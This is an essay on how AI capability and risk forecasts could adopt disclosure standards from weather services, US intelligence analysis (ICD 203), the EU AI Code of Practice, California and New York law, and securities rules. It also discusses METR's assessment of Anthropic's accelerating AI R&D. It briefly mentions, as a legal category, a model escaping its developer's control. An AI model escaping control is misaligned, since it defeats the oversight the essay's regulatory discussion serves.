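Neighbouring weather offices should keep their rain probabilities within 20 percentage points of each other where their areas meet, so that a town on the boundary doesn't get two widely different official forecasts. Forecasters can still describe disagreement between models in the forecast discussion. AI forecasters have no similar arrangement for keeping their forecasts consistent with each other.

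### The hurricane cone

When a hurricane approaches, American television stations show a white cone that widens along the storm's expected path. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) bases the cone's width on errors in its past forecasts. Its forecasters predict the position of the storm's centre at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Around each position, they draw a circle just large enough to contain two-thirds of the errors in official forecasts made that far ahead over the previous five years. The cone is the area that the circles sweep out along the track, according to *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*.

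The radii for the Atlantic come from the annual update by the National Hurricane Center (2026):

| Hours ahead | Radius in 2025 (nautical miles) | Radius in 2026 (nautical miles) | Radius in 2026 (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 39 | 39 | 72 |
| 48 | 67 | 62 | 115 |
| 72 | 100 | 95 | 176 |
| 96 | 142 | 134 | 248 |
| 120 | 213 | 200 | 370 |

The centre of the storm should fall outside any given circle about one time in three. The cone shows only where the centre is likely to go, and dangerous wind and flooding can extend far beyond it. The cone is also the same width for every storm in a season, even when the models agree closely about one storm and disagree widely about another.

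The choice of two-thirds is a convention, which PreventionWeb, a UN website on disaster risk, describes as a compromise between a cone that is too narrow and one that is too broad. The first cones, in 2002, used the average error over ten years, and the present method dates from 2007. During the 2026 season the National Hurricane Center also issued an experimental cone, which uses ellipses to separate errors in the storm's speed from errors in its direction. Each ellipse should contain the storm's centre 90% of the time.

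For coastal flooding, the center maps the water level that has a 10% chance of being exceeded at each place and calls this a reasonable worst case. Emergency managers can plan for that level without interpreting a full set of probabilities.

The National Hurricane Center bases the size of its forecast cone on its recent errors, so readers can see how accurate its forecasts have been without looking up a separate report. Someone who has published many short-term forecasts of AI test scores could build a range the same way. The method assumes that future errors will resemble recent ones, which is fairly safe for hurricane tracks but much more doubtful for AI.

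### Warnings based on damage

Gusts of 100 km/h do more damage in summer, when trees are in leaf, than in winter. A warning based only on wind speed doesn't account for this difference. In its *Guidelines on Multi-hazard Impact-based Forecast and Warning Services*, WMO (2015) therefore advised weather services to tell people about the possible effects of the weather as well as the expected weather.

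Such impact-based warnings often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity of damage on the other. Each box is coloured, usually from green to red, to show the warning level. Forecasters know the weather but may know little about a town's drains or hospitals, and WMO's *Glossary* (2022) recommends that they develop the matrix with disaster agencies. The same division of labour would make sense for AI. A forecaster may be able to estimate when AI systems will be able to do most accounting work, but a labour ministry is better placed to judge what would happen to accountants.

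A warning colour combines likelihood and impact, so it doesn't show either one separately. A yellow warning from the UK's Met Office can mean that minor disruption is likely or that severe damage is possible but unlikely. The Met Office therefore also shows its matrix of likelihood and impact, with a tick in the relevant box.

The choice of box in a risk matrix can be arbitrary. A storm might have a 70% chance of causing at least minor damage, a 30% chance of at least moderate damage and a 5% chance of severe damage. Two forecasters who agree on all these probabilities could still choose different boxes, because the storm fits three. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) identifies perverse warnings and a lack of objective verification as problems with the method, and proposes rules for deriving the warning level from the probabilities and scoring the warning afterwards. Rankings of AI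 risks as "high" or "medium" have the same weakness if they do not give likelihood and severity separately.

### Who pays the forecaster

The 2008 guidelines contain no rule on conflicts of interest, and the American instructions on forecast discussions don't require forecasters to declare any. Public employment limits many such conflicts instead. Forecasters at a national weather service earn the same salary whatever they predict, and US law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in official matters that affect their own finances.

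Scoring forecasts against outcomes also helps, because it can reveal a persistent bias, whatever the cause. Public forecasters have incentives too. People are likely to blame a weather service more for missing a storm than for a false alarm, so its forecasters may be tempted to overstate the danger. A rule on declaring financial interests would not catch this bias.

Private companies also sell forecasts tailored to particular customers. The National Weather Service endorses none of them, according to its *NWS Reference Guide*. The American Meteorological Society certifies consulting meteorologists and has a code of conduct, but people can sell forecasts without certification.

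Public employment and scoring don't protect AI forecasts from conflicts of interest as they do weather forecasts. Many of the best-informed AI forecasters work for AI companies or own shares in them, and the government will have acted on a ten-year forecast long before anyone can score it. Officials need to know about a forecaster's interests in advance to allow for them, so the actuaries' disclosure rule is a better model here than the weather services' standards, which don't address disclosure.

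## What intelligence analysts must show

Intelligence analysts work under conditions similar to those AI forecasters face. They judge events that may happen only once, such as an invasion or a coup, from incomplete evidence, and some of their sources want to mislead them. Unlike weather forecasters, they seldom have a long record of similar cases to help them correct their probabilities. The American rules for analysts therefore focus on the reasoning they must show the reader.

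The main text is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, which binds all 18 US intelligence agencies. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them. In 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required ODNI to make someone responsible for keeping finished intelligence objective, timely and independent of politics. The Director issued the first version of the directive in June 2007 and the current one in January 2015. Two later technical amendments gave more independence to the official who hears complaints about bias and made yearly training in the standards compulsory.

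### The standards

Every analytic report must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, and based on all available intelligence. The fifth overall standard requires it to follow nine standards of "tradecraft", the profession's word for its working methods. Analysts should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgements;
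3. distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. address what matters to the reader, including the implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how their judgements have changed or stayed the same;
8. make accurate judgements;
9. use charts, maps and other visual material where it helps.

According to *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020), CENTRA Technology's report on an ODNI-sponsored conference, the ninth standard dates from 2014, when President Obama had begun receiving his briefings on an iPad.

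Most of the detailed rules in ICD 203 use "should", and analysts apply them to suit the report's purpose, sources and deadline. An actuary who departs from a standard has to disclose it, but ICD 203 has no such rule, so an analyst who leaves out the analysis of alternatives because a briefing is due in an hour need not tell the reader.

The directive omits three of the eight questions. Analysts don't have to give their names, declare their interests or report how their past forecasts turned out. As federal employees, they are subject to the same criminal law on financial conflicts as government weather forecasters, but their reports don't disclose their interests.

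### Sources, assumptions and alternatives

Analysts should tell the reader what could make a source unreliable, including its age, its access to the facts, its motives and possible bias, and the chance that somebody is using it to deceive. ODNI also strongly encourages a short summary of the sources' overall strength and which ones matter most to the main judgements. For example, an analyst who relies on an AI company's own account of how much of its research AI systems now do should explain that the company has better access to the facts than anyone else, but also a commercial reason to impress investors. The rule doesn't cover the analyst's own interests.

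The directive defines an assumption as a supposition used to frame or support an argument. Analysts should state an assumption openly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain how an error in the assumption would affect the judgement and, where appropriate, identify signs that would change the judgement.

Under this rule, an analyst who forecast a four-week METR time horizon for November 2028 would have to state that the date assumes a steady doubling time, and how much earlier it would be if the doubling time were shorter. The analyst might then name an indicator, such as two successive leading models that fall well short of the trend. This rule is more useful than the actuaries' rule to an official without technical training, because it also requires analysts to state the consequences of being wrong.

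Analysts should assess plausible alternatives to their main judgement, particularly when they forecast trends or when an improbable event would have large effects. AI timelines and risk estimates usually meet both conditions. Analysts should discuss the assumptions behind each alternative, how likely it is or what it would mean for the country, and which signs would make it more or less likely.

### Explaining a change of view

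A report should make clear whether its main judgements agree with earlier published analysis, differ from it, or cover the subject for the first time. Analysts should avoid stock phrases and show how new information or different reasoning led to the current judgement. In a daily report, they only need to note changes. They should point out important disagreements between agencies.

This wording avoids the actuaries' dispute over when an earlier conclusion is "invalid". It would suit AI forecasters well if it also covered changes in what is being forecast, such as Kokotajlo's move from AGI to automated AI research.

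### The words for likelihood

In 1951 American intelligence officers wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had thought the phrase meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

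Sherman Kent proposed fixed meanings for five phrases in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay for an intelligence journal. "Almost certain" would mean 93% (give or take about 6 points), "probable" 75% (about 12), "chances about even" 50% (about 10), "probably not" 30% (about 10), and "almost certainly not" 7% (about 5). Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, disliked attaching numbers to words.

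The agencies tried other systems over the following decades. In a 1976 experiment, the Defense Intelligence Agency gave percentages for its judgements and letters for its confidence in the sources, according to a National Intelligence University research note (ODNI, 2024). The agency later dropped the system. After the 2004 law, the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies, put a box headed "What We Mean When We Say" in its reports to define the terms.

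ICD 203 now has a seven-step probability scale with two equivalent sets of terms. An analyst must choose one set, or add a disclaimer if the report mixes them. British analysts use a "probability yardstick" from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office the government created after an inquiry into its intelligence on Iraq. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a third scale, which Mastrandrea and colleagues set out in a 2010 guidance note for its Fifth Assessment Report.

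| ICD 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
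| Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely, or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

Adjacent American steps share an endpoint, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British steps have gaps between them, and Kokotajlo's 50% falls into one. The IPCC's steps overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", and the IPCC expects authors to use the more precise term if the evidence supports it.

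The same word can mean different things in intelligence assessments and IPCC reports. An event with a 60% probability is "likely" in an American or British intelligence assessment but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. Experiments have also found that readers often ignore the official definitions of such words. An AI forecaster who uses one of these scales should name it and also give the numerical probability.

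The American scale is particularly awkward for AI risk estimates. Its lowest category, "almost no chance", includes a 2% chance of catastrophe, so an official could easily dismiss that risk. The scale has no term for probabilities below 1%.

### Why likelihood and confidence stay apart

ICD 203 forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An invented example shows why:

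- **Wrong:** "We have low confidence that Country A will probably match the best American AI systems by the end of 2028."
- **Right:** "Country A will probably match the best American AI systems by the end of 2028. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one source, who left the country's AI programme two years ago."

A minister could read the first version to mean that Country A will probably fail. The second shows that the event is more likely than not, that the evidence is thin, and why.

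Officials need to know both the likelihood of an outcome and how confident analysts are in that estimate, because the same likelihood can call for different actions. If analysts have high confidence in a 50% likelihood, more research will not help much and the official should prepare for either outcome. If they have low confidence, it may be worth gathering better evidence before deciding.

Probability and confidence are still connected. Researchers at the National Intelligence University considered it plausible for an analyst to write that one country will "probably" invade another and to have moderate confidence in that judgment. They thought it was nonsense to call the invasion "almost certain" and have low confidence, since someone with weak evidence has no good reason to be nearly sure. The same objection would apply to an AI forecaster who gives a 95% probability of AGI by a certain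 year and then calls the evidence poor.

The research note ODNI released is mainly a criticism of how the agencies use confidence levels. The 2007 directive required analysts to state their confidence but didn't define the term. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, and they disagreed about what each label required. All looked mainly at source quality, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Senior readers complained of confusion, and in 2013 ODNI told the writers of its most important reports to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements, a practice that became the 2015 rule.

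The 2015 text partly addresses the criticism by listing possible grounds for confidence: the logic and evidence behind a judgement, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. It doesn't explain how much of each an analyst needs for "high" rather than "moderate" confidence, and the researchers reported in 2019 that the confusion had continued. They proposed four options for discussion: better guidance, a more rigorous concept, a replacement, or no change.

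Scientific panels have more developed standards. Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. They add a likelihood only when they can quantify the uncertainty, usually for high-confidence findings. They should not treat confidence as a probability, and they should include a "traceable account", a passage showing how they got from the studies to the rating.

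The IPCC doesn't separate likelihood from confidence as strictly as ICD 203 does. In 2013 it wrote that 1983–2012 was likely the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere in 1,400 years, and added "medium confidence" in the same sentence.

Panels that assess AI could use the IPCC method with little change, but they should be careful about treating agreement among forecasters as evidence. Many AI forecasters rely on the same few measurements, such as METR's, and read each other's work, so ten forecasters who agree may provide little more evidence than two. The IPCC's guidance already warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

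### Who checks the work

ODNI must review reports from across the agencies, and each agency must also run its own reviews. ODNI's *Objectivity*, an archived web page, mentions evaluations of hundreds of finished reports, interviews with senior readers, and a survey of analysts on how well the agencies preserve objectivity.

The reviewers use a 26-page rating scale that ODNI has not published. According to Tim van Gelder of the SWARM Project, a research group that studied the scale, two reviewers agree on a rating for each tradecraft standard, usually from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), and a third checks the result. In one of the group's experiments, individual raters often disagreed, but combining three people's independent ratings gave reasonably consistent results.

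That somewhat supports ODNI's practice of using three reviewers, although ODNI's reviewers confer and the experiment's participants did not. In another study by the group, ratings on the scale broadly matched the judgement of the group's own experts. Neither study used ODNI's real reviewers on real intelligence, so outsiders don't know how reliable the official ratings are.

Van Gelder's more serious worry is that a tired reviewer may reward the appearance of good analysis. A reviewer can easily check whether a report has a passage on assumptions, but will find it much harder to check whether the passage identifies the assumptions that matter. Participants at the 2020 conference also worried about box-checking, and said that managers often reward analysts for the number of reports they publish. Any checklist for AI forecasts, including the eight questions, could fail in this way.

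Reviewers also can't tell from a new report whether its forecasts will come true. For accuracy, ODNI's scale replaces the four grades with "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". These labels seem to describe how the analyst expressed the judgement. According to CENTRA Technology, analysts at Australia's Office of National Intelligence assess after a year whether their main judgements still hold, and defend the assessment before a senior manager. The reviews take time away from new work, and analysts may come to think that only the main judgements matter. An AI research group could do the same with little effort.

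### Independence from politics

Under ICD 203, analysts must not distort an assessment to promote a policy or shape it to please a particular audience. Those who believe someone has broken this rule can go to the analytic ombuds, an official who gives confidential advice, arbitrates and can open an inquiry. The original 2015 text gave this position to the head of ODNI's own standards group, but the amended text requires a senior executive with no other job in ODNI. Analysts at other agencies must try their own agency's procedures first, unless they think these will not keep the complaint confidential.

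The ombuds still reports to a deputy of the Director of National Intelligence. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, called the arrangement "a complaint box held by the perpetrator", because the pressure may come from the director. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, wants Congress to let the ombuds report directly to its oversight committees. Curlee also wants Congress to write the standards into law so that a director can't simply rewrite them.

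The current administration has not withdrawn the directive, but it has removed analysts and reports while accusing them of bias. In 2025 the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government had not directed a criminal gang to enter the United States, which weakened the administration's legal case for deportations. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, removed the council's acting chair. Curlee, who had commissioned the assessment as a White House official, attributes the removal to the assessment's conclusion. ODNI said Gabbard removed the council's leaders for leaking classified information.

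In August 2025 Gabbard also abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote a long-range forecast called *Global Trends* every four years. ODNI said the group's latest draft violated tradecraft standards, without specifying which, and promoted an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". ICD 203 does not require forecasts to agree with the President's priorities, and its rule on independence bars analysts from shaping their judgments to suit a policy preference.

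In February 2026 the CIA (2026) retracted or substantially revised 19 reports from the previous decade, saying they fell short of its standards and were not politically independent. An advisory board appointed by the President had identified the reports, and an internal review led by the CIA's deputy director agreed. CNN's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026) reported that Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that intelligence professionals should make such decisions. Stabile's *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (2026) examined one of the retracted reports, on women in white supremacist violence, and considered its analysis strong.

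The administration argues that it is restoring objectivity, and it has some evidence. A CIA review of the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference found a rushed timetable and too much involvement by agency heads. Curlee accepts that the review found real problems but points out that a bipartisan Senate inquiry had endorsed the assessment itself.

Published standards also help critics of the government. In July 2026 the White House released a three-page CIA note alleging that China had set out to defeat President Trump. Curlee noticed that it had no date, no authoring office, no description of its sources, and none of the required words for likelihood.

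Analysts appear to have felt political pressure. Jim Himes, who will chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027, said a legally required survey showed staff starting to "feel very real political pressure" in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say* (Reuters, November 2026). ODNI had also shrunk to little more than half its January 2025 size by July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026), and about 20 people had left the National Intelligence Council.

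*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August 2026, also took charge of AI policy at the White House in October. If the agencies now assess the risks of AI, their analysts will work for an official who has his own AI policy to defend.

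## Legal duties that already apply to AI companies' forecasts

A few laws apply to AI companies' forecasts, although most of them exist to prevent disasters or protect investors and affect forecasts only incidentally. The rules for actuaries, weather forecasters and intelligence analysts do not bind AI companies. A European code comes closest to a professional standard for AI timelines.

### The European Code of Practice

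The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms on a very large scale. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts, which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the chapter on safety and security.

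Companies that sign this chapter generally divide each systemic risk into tiers based on measurable abilities of the model. In a hypothetical example for cyberattacks, the first tier is a model that helps skilled hackers work faster, and the second is a model that can break into a well-defended company on its own. A company whose best model has reached the first tier must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that goes beyond it, which is an AI timeline with a defined target.

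The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions". Because the wording is "may", a company could apparently give a single year instead. It must support the estimate with justifications, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties", and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies.

Each company puts its estimates in its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risks. It gives the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. The company must reassess the framework at least once a year and explain how and why it changed. If its estimate moved from 2029 to 2027, the Office should be able to look up the reason.

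The public may never see the estimate, because companies only need to publish a summary of the framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information.

The requirements for AI risk estimates are looser. A company must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it may express the estimate as a single word such as "moderate". It may also write "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" without giving a number for "unlikely", a word that intelligence analysts and climate scientists define differently.

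Companies must also allow a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues suggest that the margin should depend partly on how accurate similar assessments have been. A company that followed this advice would have to check the accuracy of its past forecasts, which the American actuarial standard does not require.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the duty to estimate timelines. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation. TechInformed found no Chinese companies among the first signatories. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act, but can presumably do so without forecasting when they will reach the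 next tier.

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to correct a problem, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

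These powers are a weak check on forecasts. The fines are for breaking the Act, and a company does not break it by making a reasonable estimate that turns out wrong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November, but mainly about past safety incidents and what the companies had changed since. It also describes an open letter from several civil society groups, which warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Verification will be especially hard for timelines, because much of the evidence comes from unreleased models.

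### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its strictest duties apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Without the summaries, officials could know very little about internal use, because a company may use a model for months before selling access to it.

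A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. This defines the outcome much more clearly than most AI risk estimates do. But the law sets no period for the estimate and doesn't require a probability, so a summary that calls the risk "low" could comply.

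The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Reports of safety incidents are also exempt, although the state shares them with legislators and the governor, sometimes in redacted form, according to CalMatters (2025).

California's SB 53 prohibits a developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. PolicyRisk notes that the ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

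Suppose a company tells a state senator that there is at most a 1% chance of such an incident next year, while its own safety team estimates 10%. Nobody can prove the 1% wrong in advance, but the Attorney General could compare the two numbers. The ban therefore works best against companies that misstate their own beliefs. It does little about a forecast that is careless but sincere, and it probably doesn't cover a forecast of AI timelines alone, which isn't a statement about catastrophic risk.

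One reader of the LessWrong summary commented that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. The good-faith exception should reduce that worry, but a cautious lawyer may still advise an executive to say nothing. The ban would work better if companies also had a duty to disclose their forecasts.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it closely resembles the Californian law and has the same revenue threshold. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. Like the Californian law, it does not require AI timelines.

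No federal statute sets comparable duties for AI companies. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court could set the two laws aside.

### What companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors who buy the shares can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the filing contains a material misstatement, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't.

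Forecasts are difficult for securities law because an honest forecast can still turn out wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour for "forward-looking statements", which include forecasts. It protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company labels it as one and gives meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Without such warnings, the Act still protects the company unless the investor proves that the company knew the forecast was false.

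Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbour. Investors know least about a company at that point, and its owners have the most to gain from optimistic forecasts.

A company going public still has some protection for its forecasts. Courts can dismiss a claim if specific warnings made the forecast's risks clear. An older SEC rule protects forecasts made in good faith and on a reasonable basis, including those in a first registration statement, but it defines forecasts mainly in financial terms. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for it that a reasonable investor would need. For example, an executive who writes "we believe" without having looked into the matter may imply that the company investigated when it did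 not.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress. The policy applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said its conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A forecast therefore triggered a safety commitment, and Anthropic reported this in a document that exposes the company to lawsuits.

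An intelligence analyst making the same judgement would have to explain the assumptions behind it and the quality of the evidence. Under *Omnicare*, Anthropic has to disclose only enough about its reasons to avoid misleading investors. Officials who read the filing also benefit from this duty, but the filing is written for investors, who want to know what faster progress means for revenue, while a government needs to know how soon it may have to act.

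### An outside check on Anthropic

Five days before that filing, METR published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR's staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

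METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests, which had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8).

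That interval reflects the scatter in the data, but other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought this lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores had been understated, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than other companies'. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

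Few AI forecasts come with this much information about their weaknesses, and the news coverage could not include all of it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, leaving out the range and the fact that the finding applies only to well-specified tasks.

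Readers also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since describing which research methods work would help competitors and could speed up AI progress. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell which consideration decided a particular redaction.

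METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Actuaries similarly disclose departures from their standards, so readers at least know what is missing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

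METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its private report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The two statements are consistent, but only readers of the private report could see how close the estimate was to two. Publishing a range would have let everyone see this.

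In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions.

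None of this directly tests the forecast in the S-1, because METR measured recent progress and Anthropic based its statement on models it had yet to build. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic agreed that the threshold applied but not that existing models were enough to trigger it.

### The eight questions

The table compares the European code, California's law and the American rules for initial public offerings. METR's assessment does not appear because it is voluntary.

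| Question | EU code | SB 53 | First public offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The company, which must describe who manages systemic risks | The company | The company, its directors and the executives who sign |
| What exactly is forecast, and by when? | When a model will go beyond the highest tier reached so far | Catastrophic risk, with no set period | Whatever the company chooses to forecast |
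| On what assumptions? | Required | Not required | The SEC encourages companies to state the main ones behind financial projections |
| With what range or probability? | Optional for timelines; a word is enough for risks | Not required | Not required |
| On what evidence, and how good is it? | A justification that covers uncertainties | A summary of the company's assessment | Enough that the forecast doesn't mislead |
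| What changed since the last forecast? | A record of changes to the framework, with reasons | Not required | Corrections to the filing, but no comparison with earlier forecasts |
| What interests does the forecaster have? | Not required | Not required | Major shareholdings, executives' pay and their dealings with the company |
| How did past forecasts turn out? | Suggested as one factor in the safety margin | Not required | The SEC suggests considering it for financial projections |

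Only the securities rules require companies to disclose financial interests in detail. Under the European code, a company can instead assign the monitoring of systemic risks to a senior manager who is not also responsible for research or products. This may reduce the pressure on that manager, but the manager could still own many of the company's shares.

The AI Office could do some of the missing verification. Companies have to define their tiers in measurable terms and update their frameworks at least yearly, so the Office will gradually collect dated forecasts that it can compare with later models. It could then publish the typical error across all signatories without revealing any company's estimate.

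## Whether an AI forecast should carry a probability at all

The European code lets an AI company call a risk "unlikely" without giving a number, and California's law doesn't require a probability at all. Some critics of AI forecasting think officials are better off without a number for the gravest AI risks, because nobody can support one. But an official who must decide whether to pay for a precaution has a practical reason to want a probability.

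### What a probability is for

The cost–loss rule for deciding when to evacuate a town also applies to AI safeguards. A safeguard is worth buying when the probability of the loss exceeds the safeguard's cost divided by the loss it would avoid. If a safeguard costs $10 billion and would avoid a loss of $200 billion, the threshold is 5%. At a probability of 8%, a government without the safeguard loses $16 billion on average, so the safeguard is worth buying. At 3%, it loses only $6 billion on average, which is less than the safeguard costs.

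A yes-or-no forecast serves some users badly. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, compared European rain forecasts from the summer of 2014 made by a single detailed model run, which gives "rain" or "no rain", with those made by an ensemble, which gives a probability. The ensemble was more useful whatever the user's costs. For people whose precautions cost very little compared with the loss, as precautions against catastrophe often do, the single run was no better than knowing how often it normally rains.

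Suppose the forecaster can only say that the probability lies between 1% and 10%. The table shows what this range implies for three safeguards that would each avoid the loss of 200.

| Cost of safeguard | Threshold | If the probability is 1% | If the probability is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | Buy | Buy |
| 10 | 5% | Don't buy | Buy |
| 30 | 15% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

Even this wide range is enough to decide on the cheap safeguard and the expensive one. For the one that costs 10, the official needs to know how the forecaster spreads belief across the range. If 1% and 10% are equally plausible, the average is 5.5%, which narrowly favours buying. Forecasters who think in orders of magnitude may prefer the geometric mean, about 3.2%, which favours not buying. An official who mainly wants to avoid the larger mistake would buy, because buying loses 8 on average if the probability is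 really 1%, while not buying loses 10 on average if it is really 10%.

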